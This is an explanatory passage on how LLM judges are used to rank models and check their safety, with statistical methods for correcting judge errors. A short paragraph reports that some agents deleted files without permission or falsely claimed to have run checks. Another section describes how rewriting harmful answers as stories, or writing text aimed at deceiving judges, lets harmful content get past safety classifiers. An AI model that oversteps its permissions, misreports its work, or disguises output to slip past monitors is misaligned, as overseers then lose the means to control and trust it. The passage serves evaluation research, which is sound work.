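Arena's 2026 data contain a milder version of the same problem, in which popular models aren't always the most accurate. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site introduced an optional ranking on 14 July that combines votes with factual accuracy. Models break sampled answers into separate claims, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, with a correction based on claims that annotators had verified. The ranking then fits one set of strengths to two kinds of result:

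$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}}(\beta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}(\beta)$$

The first part of the formula measures how badly the strengths predict the votes, and the second measures how badly they predict which answer was more accurate. The weight $w$ is 25% by default. The formula also includes a small penalty to keep the estimates stable. If only one answer contains checkable claims, the accuracy result is a tie when those claims are broadly true and a loss for that answer when they are false.

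Arena checked more than 2 million claims. In ordinary chat, models averaged five claims per answer and 87% of claims were true, or about two false claims in every three answers. A model's popularity had only a weak positive correlation with its accuracy. As the weight on accuracy rose, most of the top models lost points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 lost the most. Some decline is expected, because models that excel on one measure usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it. These data do not show that tuning for votes caused the errors.

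Unlike style control, this method doesn't require guessing which features might mislead voters. Arena argues that it's reasonable to reward good style, since communicating clearly is part of a chatbot's job, and that the danger is an attractive answer that hides errors. The new ranking measures those errors directly. However, it compares the average truth of the claims in each answer, which creates a length effect of its own. An answer with nine true claims and one false one loses to an answer with a single true claim, even if the nine were useful.

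On 30 July, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. Arena suggests using them to narrow down a large pool of models before a full round of human voting. That is a sensible use, but a reward model trained on votes can learn voters' taste for length and cheerfulness as well as their better judgements. A developer who trained a model to score well on it could reproduce the GPT-4o problem without asking users for feedback.

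On 8 October, Arena added a separate Alignment Index for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished the work. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never made. A user who saw only the final message might well have rated the agent highly.

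## Testing judges of safety against human labels of harm

A high win rate on a helpfulness benchmark is weak evidence of safety, because ordinary questions rarely give a model the chance to do harm. AlpacaEval's documentation acknowledges that the benchmark "does not measure the risks that a model could cause", and its maintainers use the *Leaderboard* page to ask other researchers for safety tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every thousand questions like AlpacaEval's. There is a 45% chance that it gives no dangerous answers to the benchmark's 805 questions. If it gives one and the judge notices, the model loses one comparison, which lowers its win rate by at most 0.12 points, the same maximum as for a dull poem.

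Pairwise judging can also penalise the safe response. If someone asks for help with a crime, one model may refuse in a sentence while another complies fluently, and a judge told to pick the more helpful answer has reason to pick the second. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when human annotators disagreed about the better answer, model judges favoured refusals that offered a solution or encouraged the person to get help over plain statements that the model couldn't comply. That preference is reasonable, but it mixes the tone of a refusal with the decision to refuse. The judges also named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so the win rate doesn't show which refusals people would dispute. A less safe model can even have the higher win rate. In Feuer and colleagues' comparison, the judge scored Magpie four times as high as Tulu, although Magpie was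 less safe.

### Missed harm and false alarms

Developers therefore also ask judges directly whether an answer is harmful. The judge may be a general-purpose model with a written policy in its prompt, or a classifier trained only to detect harm, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A false negative is a harmful answer that the judge labels safe, and a false positive is a harmless answer that it labels harmful.

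Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four classifiers on 100 answers, half of which a majority of three annotators had labelled harmful. These are the counts for the classifier released with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 44 | 6 |
| People: harmless | 11 | 39 |

The false negative rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%, and the false positive rate is 11 out of 50, or 22%. Recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, is 88%. Precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 44 out of 55, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.84 here.

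Precision falls when harm is rare, even if the judge is just as good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would catch 88 of them but also flag 2,178 harmless answers. An evaluator who counted every flagged answer as harmful would report that 23% of answers were harmful instead of 1%.

Judges differ widely in which error they make. In Eiras and colleagues' test, WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, missed 2% of harmful answers, while Google's ShieldGemma missed half. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared HarmBench's classifier with three small general-purpose models on 596 answers that people had labelled.

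| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 |

Qwen2.5-3B was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it missed 94% of the harmful ones, so a model tested with this judge would look very safe.

Larger and newer judges can make the opposite error, finding problems in harmless conversations. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured how often 20 judge configurations did this with conversations between people and AI companions. The false positive rate ranged from 3% for a small Qwen3 model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. It was 26% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates alone don't show which judge is best, because a judge that misses real harm can also have a low false positive rate.

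In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, judges reproduced human labels fairly consistently overall, but three of them, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar, missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. With one prompt, Fanar made about 20 false negatives for every false positive. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. Another judge often refused to assess the problematic answers because they triggered its safety filter. If an evaluator drops these refusals, the remaining answers look safer than the full set.

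### A change of style

Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the 100 answers as bullet points, formal news or stories, while keeping their meaning. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases. The judges' verdicts should therefore have stayed almost the same.

The stories changed the judges' results more than the bullet points, which made little difference. HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers instead of 6, raising its false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma missed 35 instead of 25, and WildGuard missed 6 instead of 1. Llama Guard missed one fewer but flagged three more harmless answers. The sample is small, so changes of a few answers could be chance, but a rise from 6 to 18 on the same content probably isn't.

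Overall accuracy only partly reflected the change. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier fell only from 83% to 75%, because the classifier flagged fewer answers overall and so made fewer false positives. A model that often answers in a narrative style could therefore appear safer than a plainer one that gives the same harmful information. In the tests, text written to deceive judges also made some of them pass every harmful answer.

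### An audit that found judges close to chance

Safety researchers often test models with adversarial prompts, which are meant to make a model break its rules. They report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which a judge flags at least one of the model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges' verdicts against 6,642 human labels, using answers from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests. Annotators rated each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the answer's information was wrong.

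The audit compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. On 2,746 answers, balanced between harmful and harmless, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The paper reports it as 53% in one place and 57% in another. Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers calculated how often a judge called JailJudge gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one. Depending on the attack, it did so between 48% and 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

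These errors can change which attacks look effective. The researchers had first run a different judge, StrongREJECT, and sent only the answers it flagged to human annotators. By the paper's counts, the annotators rated 1,437 of these answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms (the paper swaps the two percentages). On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives.

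An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer, so the risk of a false success grows with the number of answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a hundred harmless answers. The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that an attack has worked.

The near-chance accuracy applies to an unusually hard set of answers. Filtering with StrongREJECT removed most of the plain refusals, which judges easily recognise as safe, and StrongREJECT had wrongly rated every remaining harmless answer as harmful. If a model gives 900 plain refusals and 100 answers that are hard to classify, a judge that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the hard cases. The audit's finding matters because the attack success rate depends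 on those hard cases, but it doesn't estimate a judge's overall accuracy. Because of the filtering, the audit also can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

The results for HarmBench's classifier illustrate how much the sample matters:

| Answers tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 596 labelled answers (*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*) | 90% |
| 100 labelled answers (Eiras and colleagues) | 83% |
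| The same 100, rewritten as stories | 75% |
| Flagged answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 58% |
| Flagged answers from Llama-3.1-8B (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 45% |

The last two rows come from harmful requests without adversarial wording, so strange text produced by attacks can't fully explain the poor results. The filtering probably accounts for much of the drop.

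Using several judges may not help. On some requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. When the other three judges had all misclassified an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. This is a problem for rules such as the one in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which labels an answer unsafe when at least two of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flag it. The benchmark dates from September 2026, so the weaknesses of these classifiers still affect current research.

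As a partial remedy, the audit's researchers offer an easier benchmark that keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges did best. This raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But the easier benchmark would be a weaker test of how well judges recognise the harms they find difficult, such as subtle propaganda.

### Disagreement about financial advice

Many safety benchmarks focus on obvious harm such as violence, but bad advice can hurt people too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of harm. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. They translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic,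 Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges rated each answer on six criteria, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained enough warnings.

| Agreement among six judges in English | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime: is it a refusal? | 0.90 | 95% |
| Violence and crime: is it safe? | 0.60 | 92% |
| Regulated advice: is it safe? | −0.04 | 74% |

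For regulated advice, agreement on safety, as measured by alpha, was no better than chance in any of the six languages. Raw agreement stayed above 70% because most judges called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The low alpha may therefore partly reflect one judge's stricter standard rather than random verdicts. The other judges' verdicts are still not very reassuring, since GPT-4o-mini gave all its own answers the same safety verdict in every language.

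Judges also sometimes failed to notice that an answer lacked a necessary warning. GPT-4o-mini would predict a credit score range in one confident sentence, with no disclaimer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged an English answer without warnings to be safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe because the warnings were missing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge was better at noticing what an answer contained than what it left out.

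This study had no human safety labels, so it measures consistency and can't establish which judge was right. It also used automatic translation, and errors there could explain some of the differences.

Two studies that did use human labels found judges much more dependable across languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared its judge with a human annotator on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages, and found a kappa of 0.86 on whether the model had complied unsafely. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority verdict of three open models matched human labels about 94% of the time on samples balanced between harmful and harmless answers. Both studies asked a fairly simple question about compliance or harmful content. The Canadian study's main difficulty may have been deciding what counts as unsafe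 advice, which clearer instructions might help to settle.

### Following a different definition of harm

Clearer instructions only help if the judge follows them. A newspaper may need descriptions of drug use that a children's service would ban, so developers often put their own safety policy in the judge's prompt. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would apply such a policy. In the main tests, the judges classified users' requests instead of models' answers, though the researchers report similar results for both.

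The researchers first gave the judges an ordinary policy, then removed it. Average accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the judges had apparently been relying on a similar standard learned in training. The researchers then tried policies that departed from this standard. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, over 15% of verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%.

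The researchers then had judges sort the same material into "class 1" and "class 2", using the same definitions but without mentioning safety. Judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, but still less often than they should have, so they must have understood more of the definitions than their safety verdicts suggested. Most judges also had no trouble applying an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. However, when the texts included material that was harmful by normal standards but allowed under this rule, Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the texts.

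Judges made better use of new factual information. The researchers wrote 194 requests that contained slang or events from after July 2024 and were hard to assess without an explanation. Supplying the explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%, and irrelevant explanations did little damage. An evaluator can therefore help a judge interpret new language, but changing how it defines harm is harder. A judge's accuracy on human labels had no consistent correlation with how readily it followed a new policy, so accuracy doesn't identify the adaptable judges.

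### Rewording the same policy

In a two-way test like Chen and colleagues' test of scientific claims, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed either the wording or the strictness of the policy and left the material, records of what AI agents had done, as it was. They rewrote a safety policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that each rewrite preserved the meaning. Since a judge can also change its verdict at random, the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened with an identical prompt:

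$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

| Judge | Random changes | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions alone changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini's. A few percentage points can matter if a model must stay below a fixed rate of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge tested, showed no extra changes after rewording.

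In the study by Weng and colleagues, a more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of the judges' verdicts, several times as many as harmless rewording did, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges respond about as strongly to harmless rewording as to real policy changes and can't tell them apart, but that claim is stronger than their results support.

The researchers also report that 18% to 43% of the verdict changes they observed came from clear cases under an equivalent policy. The figure for Sol was 31%, but these changes were probably random, since rewording caused no extra changes in its verdicts. Even random changes are a reason to run a judge more than once before relying on its verdict in a single case.

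Weng and colleagues only asked judges to overlook less serious violations, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed or redefined whole categories of harm. This may be partly why Weng's judges seem far more responsive to policy. Half of Weng's main sample also consisted of ambiguous cases, on which people's strict and lenient labels differed. The ideal judge would therefore change about 50% of its verdicts, so 71% would be too many and 32% too few. A judge could also change verdicts in the right direction but on the wrong cases.

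### Basic checks

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) reached the much more favourable conclusion that model judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. They tested 37 general-purpose models with five kinds of prompt on 534 labelled items. Six of their eight datasets covered undesired content, including harmful behaviour, illegal activity, personal information and phishing, and the other two covered truthfulness and similarity of meaning. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also did well.

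Their task was easier in several ways. They used single exchanges in English, gave the judge a separate prompt for each subject that told it what to look for, and had not selected the answers for having fooled another judge. One person labelled everything, so the results can't show whether other people would have labelled the items the same way. Only 34 items involved adversarial prompts, and the study didn't test attempts to mislead the judge. The best score also came from a search over many combinations of model and prompt, which tends to inflate the top score slightly.

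Whether a general model or a specialised safety classifier is the better judge can depend on the prompt and data. Qwen2.5-7B passed Biskupski and Kleber's first test, which required small models to reach an average F1 of at least 0.85. It also did better on average than the specialised safety classifiers they tried. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, the same model had an F1 of only 0.29 and did far worse than HarmBench's classifier. A specialised classifier can be excellent at the task it was trained for but poor at applying a company's own rules. A general model is more flexible, but its results depend heavily on its instructions.

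Asking a judge to review its own verdict lowered F1 for nearly every combination of model and prompt. Some judges also refused to assess harmful material, and Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini because of content filters.

### Screening and safety claims

The evidence supports using judges to decide which answers people should read first. Based on the rates reported in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, HarmBench's classifier flagged about 315 of 596 answers and missed about 7 of the 270 harmful ones. If harm were much rarer, people could skip a larger share of the answers. With the same error rates and 100 harmful answers in 10,000, the judge would flag about 1,700 answers for people to read and miss about three harmful ones. People would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged answers, because a new style of answer could raise the false negative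 rate.

Judges are also useful for finding sudden changes during development. If the share of flagged answers jumps from 1% to 10% with the same questions, judge and policy, a developer has good reason to investigate. A small decrease is harder to interpret, since the new version may only have changed its style. Searching for set phrases is a poor substitute for a judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, it missed most of the unsafe answers.

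A judge's verdicts alone cannot establish that a model is safe. If a model gave 20 harmful answers, a judge with Qwen2.5-3B's recall of 0.059 would have about a 30% chance of flagging none of them, if its errors were independent. To interpret a result with no flagged answers, an evaluator needs human labels for answers from the model under test, including answers that the judge passed. The evaluator can also use these labels to correct the reported failure rate. The evaluator must also state which definition of harm the human labelers used, because the judge may have applied a different one.

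## What an imperfect judge can prove statistically

An evaluator can correct a win rate or a failure rate for a judge's mistakes without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The evaluator only needs to know how often the judge errs in each direction, and can estimate this from a human-labelled sample. For a win rate, recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of real wins that the judge counts as wins, and the false positive rate is the share of real losses that it counts as wins. The same arithmetic can correct the failure rate in a safety evaluation.

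### Correcting a judged rate

The judge's total consists of the real wins it recognises and the losses it mistakes for wins. If $\theta$ is the true win rate, TPR (true positive rate) the sensitivity and FPR the false positive rate, then on average

$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

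Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge gives a model a 60% win rate against a baseline. If the judge correctly identifies 80% of the model's wins and 80% of its losses, the true win rate is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 67%. The raw figure is too low because equal error rates pull every result towards 50%. But suppose instead that the judge favours long answers and the model writes longer ones than the baseline. The judge might recognise 90% of the model's wins but also count 35% of its losses as wins. The true win rate is then (0.60 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35), or 45%, so the model loses to the baseline more often than it wins. Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed this difference, because it is similar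 for the two judges, at 80% and 76%.

Suppose a safety judge flags 6% of answers as unsafe and has a false positive rate of 3%. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the true rate of unsafe answers is 3.9%. If its sensitivity is 0.60, the true rate is 5.3%. A developer with a 5% limit would pass the model in the first case and fail it in the second. A small error in the false positive rate also matters. If that rate is 2% instead of 3%, with sensitivity at 0.80, the estimate of unsafe answers rises from 3.9% to 5.1%.

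### The cost of estimating the errors

Evaluators don't know these error rates exactly, so the corrected rate is less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for its variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}\right]$$

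Here $p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of wins and losses in the human-labelled sample. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term in the brackets, because the other two depend on how many answers people have labelled. The factor in front grows quickly as the judge gets worse, because a judge that marks losses as wins almost as often as it marks wins correctly provides little information.

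Correcting the win rate for the judge's errors removes the judge's bias, but the result can be less precise than using the human labels alone. With 10,000 judge verdicts, 200 human labels, a true win rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time whichever answer is better, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Averaging the 200 human labels gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

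Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction improves on using human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses and the judged sample is very large, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help, even when the true win rate is 50%. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the correction helps for true win rates between about 17% and 83%. They measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found none accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, which they treat as an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

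The uncorrected rate can be precise but wrong. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals around it almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. On Arena votes for six older models, with 10% of the votes used to measure the judge's errors, the corrected intervals also had their nominal coverage, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar strength.

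### Prediction-powered inference

A more efficient method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over many answers and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a few. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

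where $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), $s$ is the human one, $N$ counts the answers that only the judge graded and $n$ those that both graded. If the judge reports 60% overall but awards five points more than people do on the shared answers, the estimate is 55%. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the shared answers are a random sample from the same source as the rest.

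The variance of the estimate is $\text{Var}(\tilde s)/N + \text{Var}(\tilde s - s)/n$. In the example with 200 human labels, the first part is negligible, and the second depends on how often the judge and people disagree. A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than human labels alone. The tuned version avoids this by mixing the two estimates:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat\theta_{\text{PP}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat\theta_{\text{human}}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

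The best weight, $\lambda^*$, is near zero for an uninformative judge and 0.59 in this example.

| Method, with 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 2.8 points |

The error-rate correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes and ignores how many wins people found in the sample. Even with the tuned weight, the 10,000 judge verdicts are worth only about 109 extra human labels, though collecting them can still be worthwhile because they are so cheap.

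### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can improve on the tuned version if all verdicts are yes or no, the samples are random, and the method makes no further assumptions about the judge. Its benefit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between judge and human verdicts on the evaluated model. Judge verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

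$$\tau_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With balanced outcomes and 80% agreement, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the limit is 1.56, so 200 human labels can give no more precision than about 312 human labels would alone, even with a million judge verdicts added. Reducing the number of human labels needed tenfold would require about 97% agreement.

Their main theorem concerns models at least as capable as the judge. If the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's true score,

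$$0.5 \le \text{agreement} \le \text{score},$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most a factor of two. The win-rate example doesn't meet this condition, because the 80% agreement exceeds the 50% score, but the general limit already keeps its gain below two.

When one outcome is rare, a judge may often agree with people and still save few or no human labels. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls 95% of them safe at random agrees with people 90.5% of the time but saves no labels. The safety judge with 80% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate agrees with people on about 96% of answers when 3.9% are unsafe, but its verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1.65.

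Agreement is also a poor measure of bias. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can score one model up to 10 points too high and another up to 10 points too low. In the worst case, it could reverse the ranking of two models whose true scores are almost 20 points apart.

Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which a judge is weaker than the models it grades and ranks them in reverse order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets the same 80 and ten more right. The judge grades both models against its own answers, so it marks A wrong on five questions and B wrong on ten. B scores lower than A because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong.

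In tests on MMLU, the gain exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain, which slightly exceeded two when one judge evaluated a model only 5% less accurate than itself.

The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain is four. Checking whether a reply contains a phone number may be such a task, but judging whether a new model's medical advice is sound probably isn't.

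### Testing whether failures are below a limit

A developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether fewer than 5% of the model's answers are unsafe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the error-rate correction into a test of such questions. The test starts by assuming that the true failure rate is at least the limit $\alpha$. It certifies the model only if the judge flags so few answers that the result would be unlikely under that assumption.

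The first step is to convert the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged answers:

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

The test then lowers $\alpha'$ to allow for sampling error, both in the judged answers and in the estimated error rates:

$$c = \hat\alpha' - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\alpha'(1-\hat\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\widehat{\text{TPR}}(1-\widehat{\text{TPR}})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\widehat{\text{FPR}}(1-\widehat{\text{FPR}})}{n_0}}$$

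Here $n_J$ is the number of judged answers, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human sample, and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of certifying a model that should fail. The model passes if the share of answers the judge flags is below $c$.

Suppose the judge flags 6% of a model's 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 1,000 others, 40 of them unsafe. If the judge's estimated sensitivity is 0.80 and its estimated false positive rate is 3%, it would flag 6.85% of answers from a model exactly at the 5% limit. Allowing for sampling error lowers the cut-off to 5.8%, so the tested model fails, even though its estimated rate of unsafe answers is only 3.9%. If the error rates were known exactly, the cut-off would be 6.4% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap", and reducing it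 requires more human labels.

The test assumes that every answer either passes or fails, that the human label is correct, and that both samples are independent random draws from the same source. It also assumes that the judge flags bad answers more often than good ones and has the same error rates in both samples. Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the risk to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe the 5% risk as strictly controlled. They acknowledge that the approximation can be poor when failures are rare or the human sample is very small, and both are common in safety testing.

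They also derive the condition under which using the judge makes the test more likely to pass a safe model than testing on human labels alone. The 6% example doesn't meet it because, at a 3% false positive rate, a large share of the flagged answers are false alarms. With sensitivity at 0.80, the false positive rate would have to be below about 1.4%. In this case, an evaluator would do better to test the 1,000 human labels directly or use prediction-powered inference.

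Feng and colleagues tried the test on simulated data, on two small models that classified toxic comments, and on answers from Alpaca-7B to safety questions, with Llama models as judges. The risk of wrongly certifying a model stayed near 5%. With a good judge, the test passed safe models considerably more often than a test using only human labels did. Prediction-powered tests usually passed safe models even more often, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test shows which of the judge's error rates needs improving. The experiments covered only small, older models, so they are better evidence for the statistical method than for any particular judge.

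### Reusing one calibration for several models

Evaluators save much more if they measure the judge's errors once and reuse the result for many models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) does this with numerical scores. It uses a small labelled sample to fit a function $f(S,X)$ that predicts the label $Y$ from the judge's score $S$ and other features $X$, such as the answer's length. If long answers get higher scores than they deserve, the function can predict a lower label for them. The evaluator then applies the function to each new model's answers.

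This works only if the function's errors average out to zero for the new model $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[Y - f(S,X)\big] = 0$$

Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend an audit, in which the evaluator labels some of the new model's answers and checks the average error. If the average error clearly differs from zero, the evaluator should either fit a new function or report no score for that model.

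The experiment used 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena and five set-ups, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true score in none of 50 repetitions, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With labels for 5% of the answers, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly, and including answer length made the ranking more accurate. The audit rejected the unhelpful set-up, whose value the function had overestimated by 0.31. However, the "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive one, but not that either agrees with people.

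The paper reports a fourteenfold cost saving over labelling every answer with GPT-5, and a simple calculation reproduces the figure. If judging one model's answers costs 1, labelling them with GPT-5 costs 16, so labelling all five models' answers costs 80. Judging all five sets and labelling 5% of one costs 5.8, about a fourteenth as much. This is compatible with Dorner's factor-of-two limit, which concerns how many labels a given precision requires without assuming that one calibration works for all five models. The saving relies on that assumption, and the calculation leaves out the labels needed to audit the other models.

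A calibration that no longer works can still pass an audit. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, an audit of 50 answers will miss an average error of 0.08 about half the time. Errors can also cancel, for example if the function overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors at different levels of the judge's score, and an evaluator worried about length could also check them at different answer lengths.

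### What breaks the guarantees

Correcting a model's win rate with judge error rates measured on another model's answers can be worse than not correcting it at all. Suppose two models each truly win 50% of comparisons. The first writes answers about as long as the baseline's, and the judge correctly labels 80% of its wins and 80% of its losses, so its measured win rate is 50%. The second writes longer answers, and the judge correctly labels 90% of its wins but counts 35% of its losses as wins, so its measured win rate is 62.5%. Correcting the second result with the error rates from the first raises the estimate to 71%, which increases the error from 12.5 points to 21. This can happen even when both models answer the same questions, because the judge's error rates also depend on the answers.

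One remedy is to measure a judge's errors separately for each kind of answer, since it may be reliable on some kinds and poor on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its estimator that does this. Separate error rates for short and long answers would help when a new model writes longer answers, but not if it also uses a new tone or format that the judge overrates.

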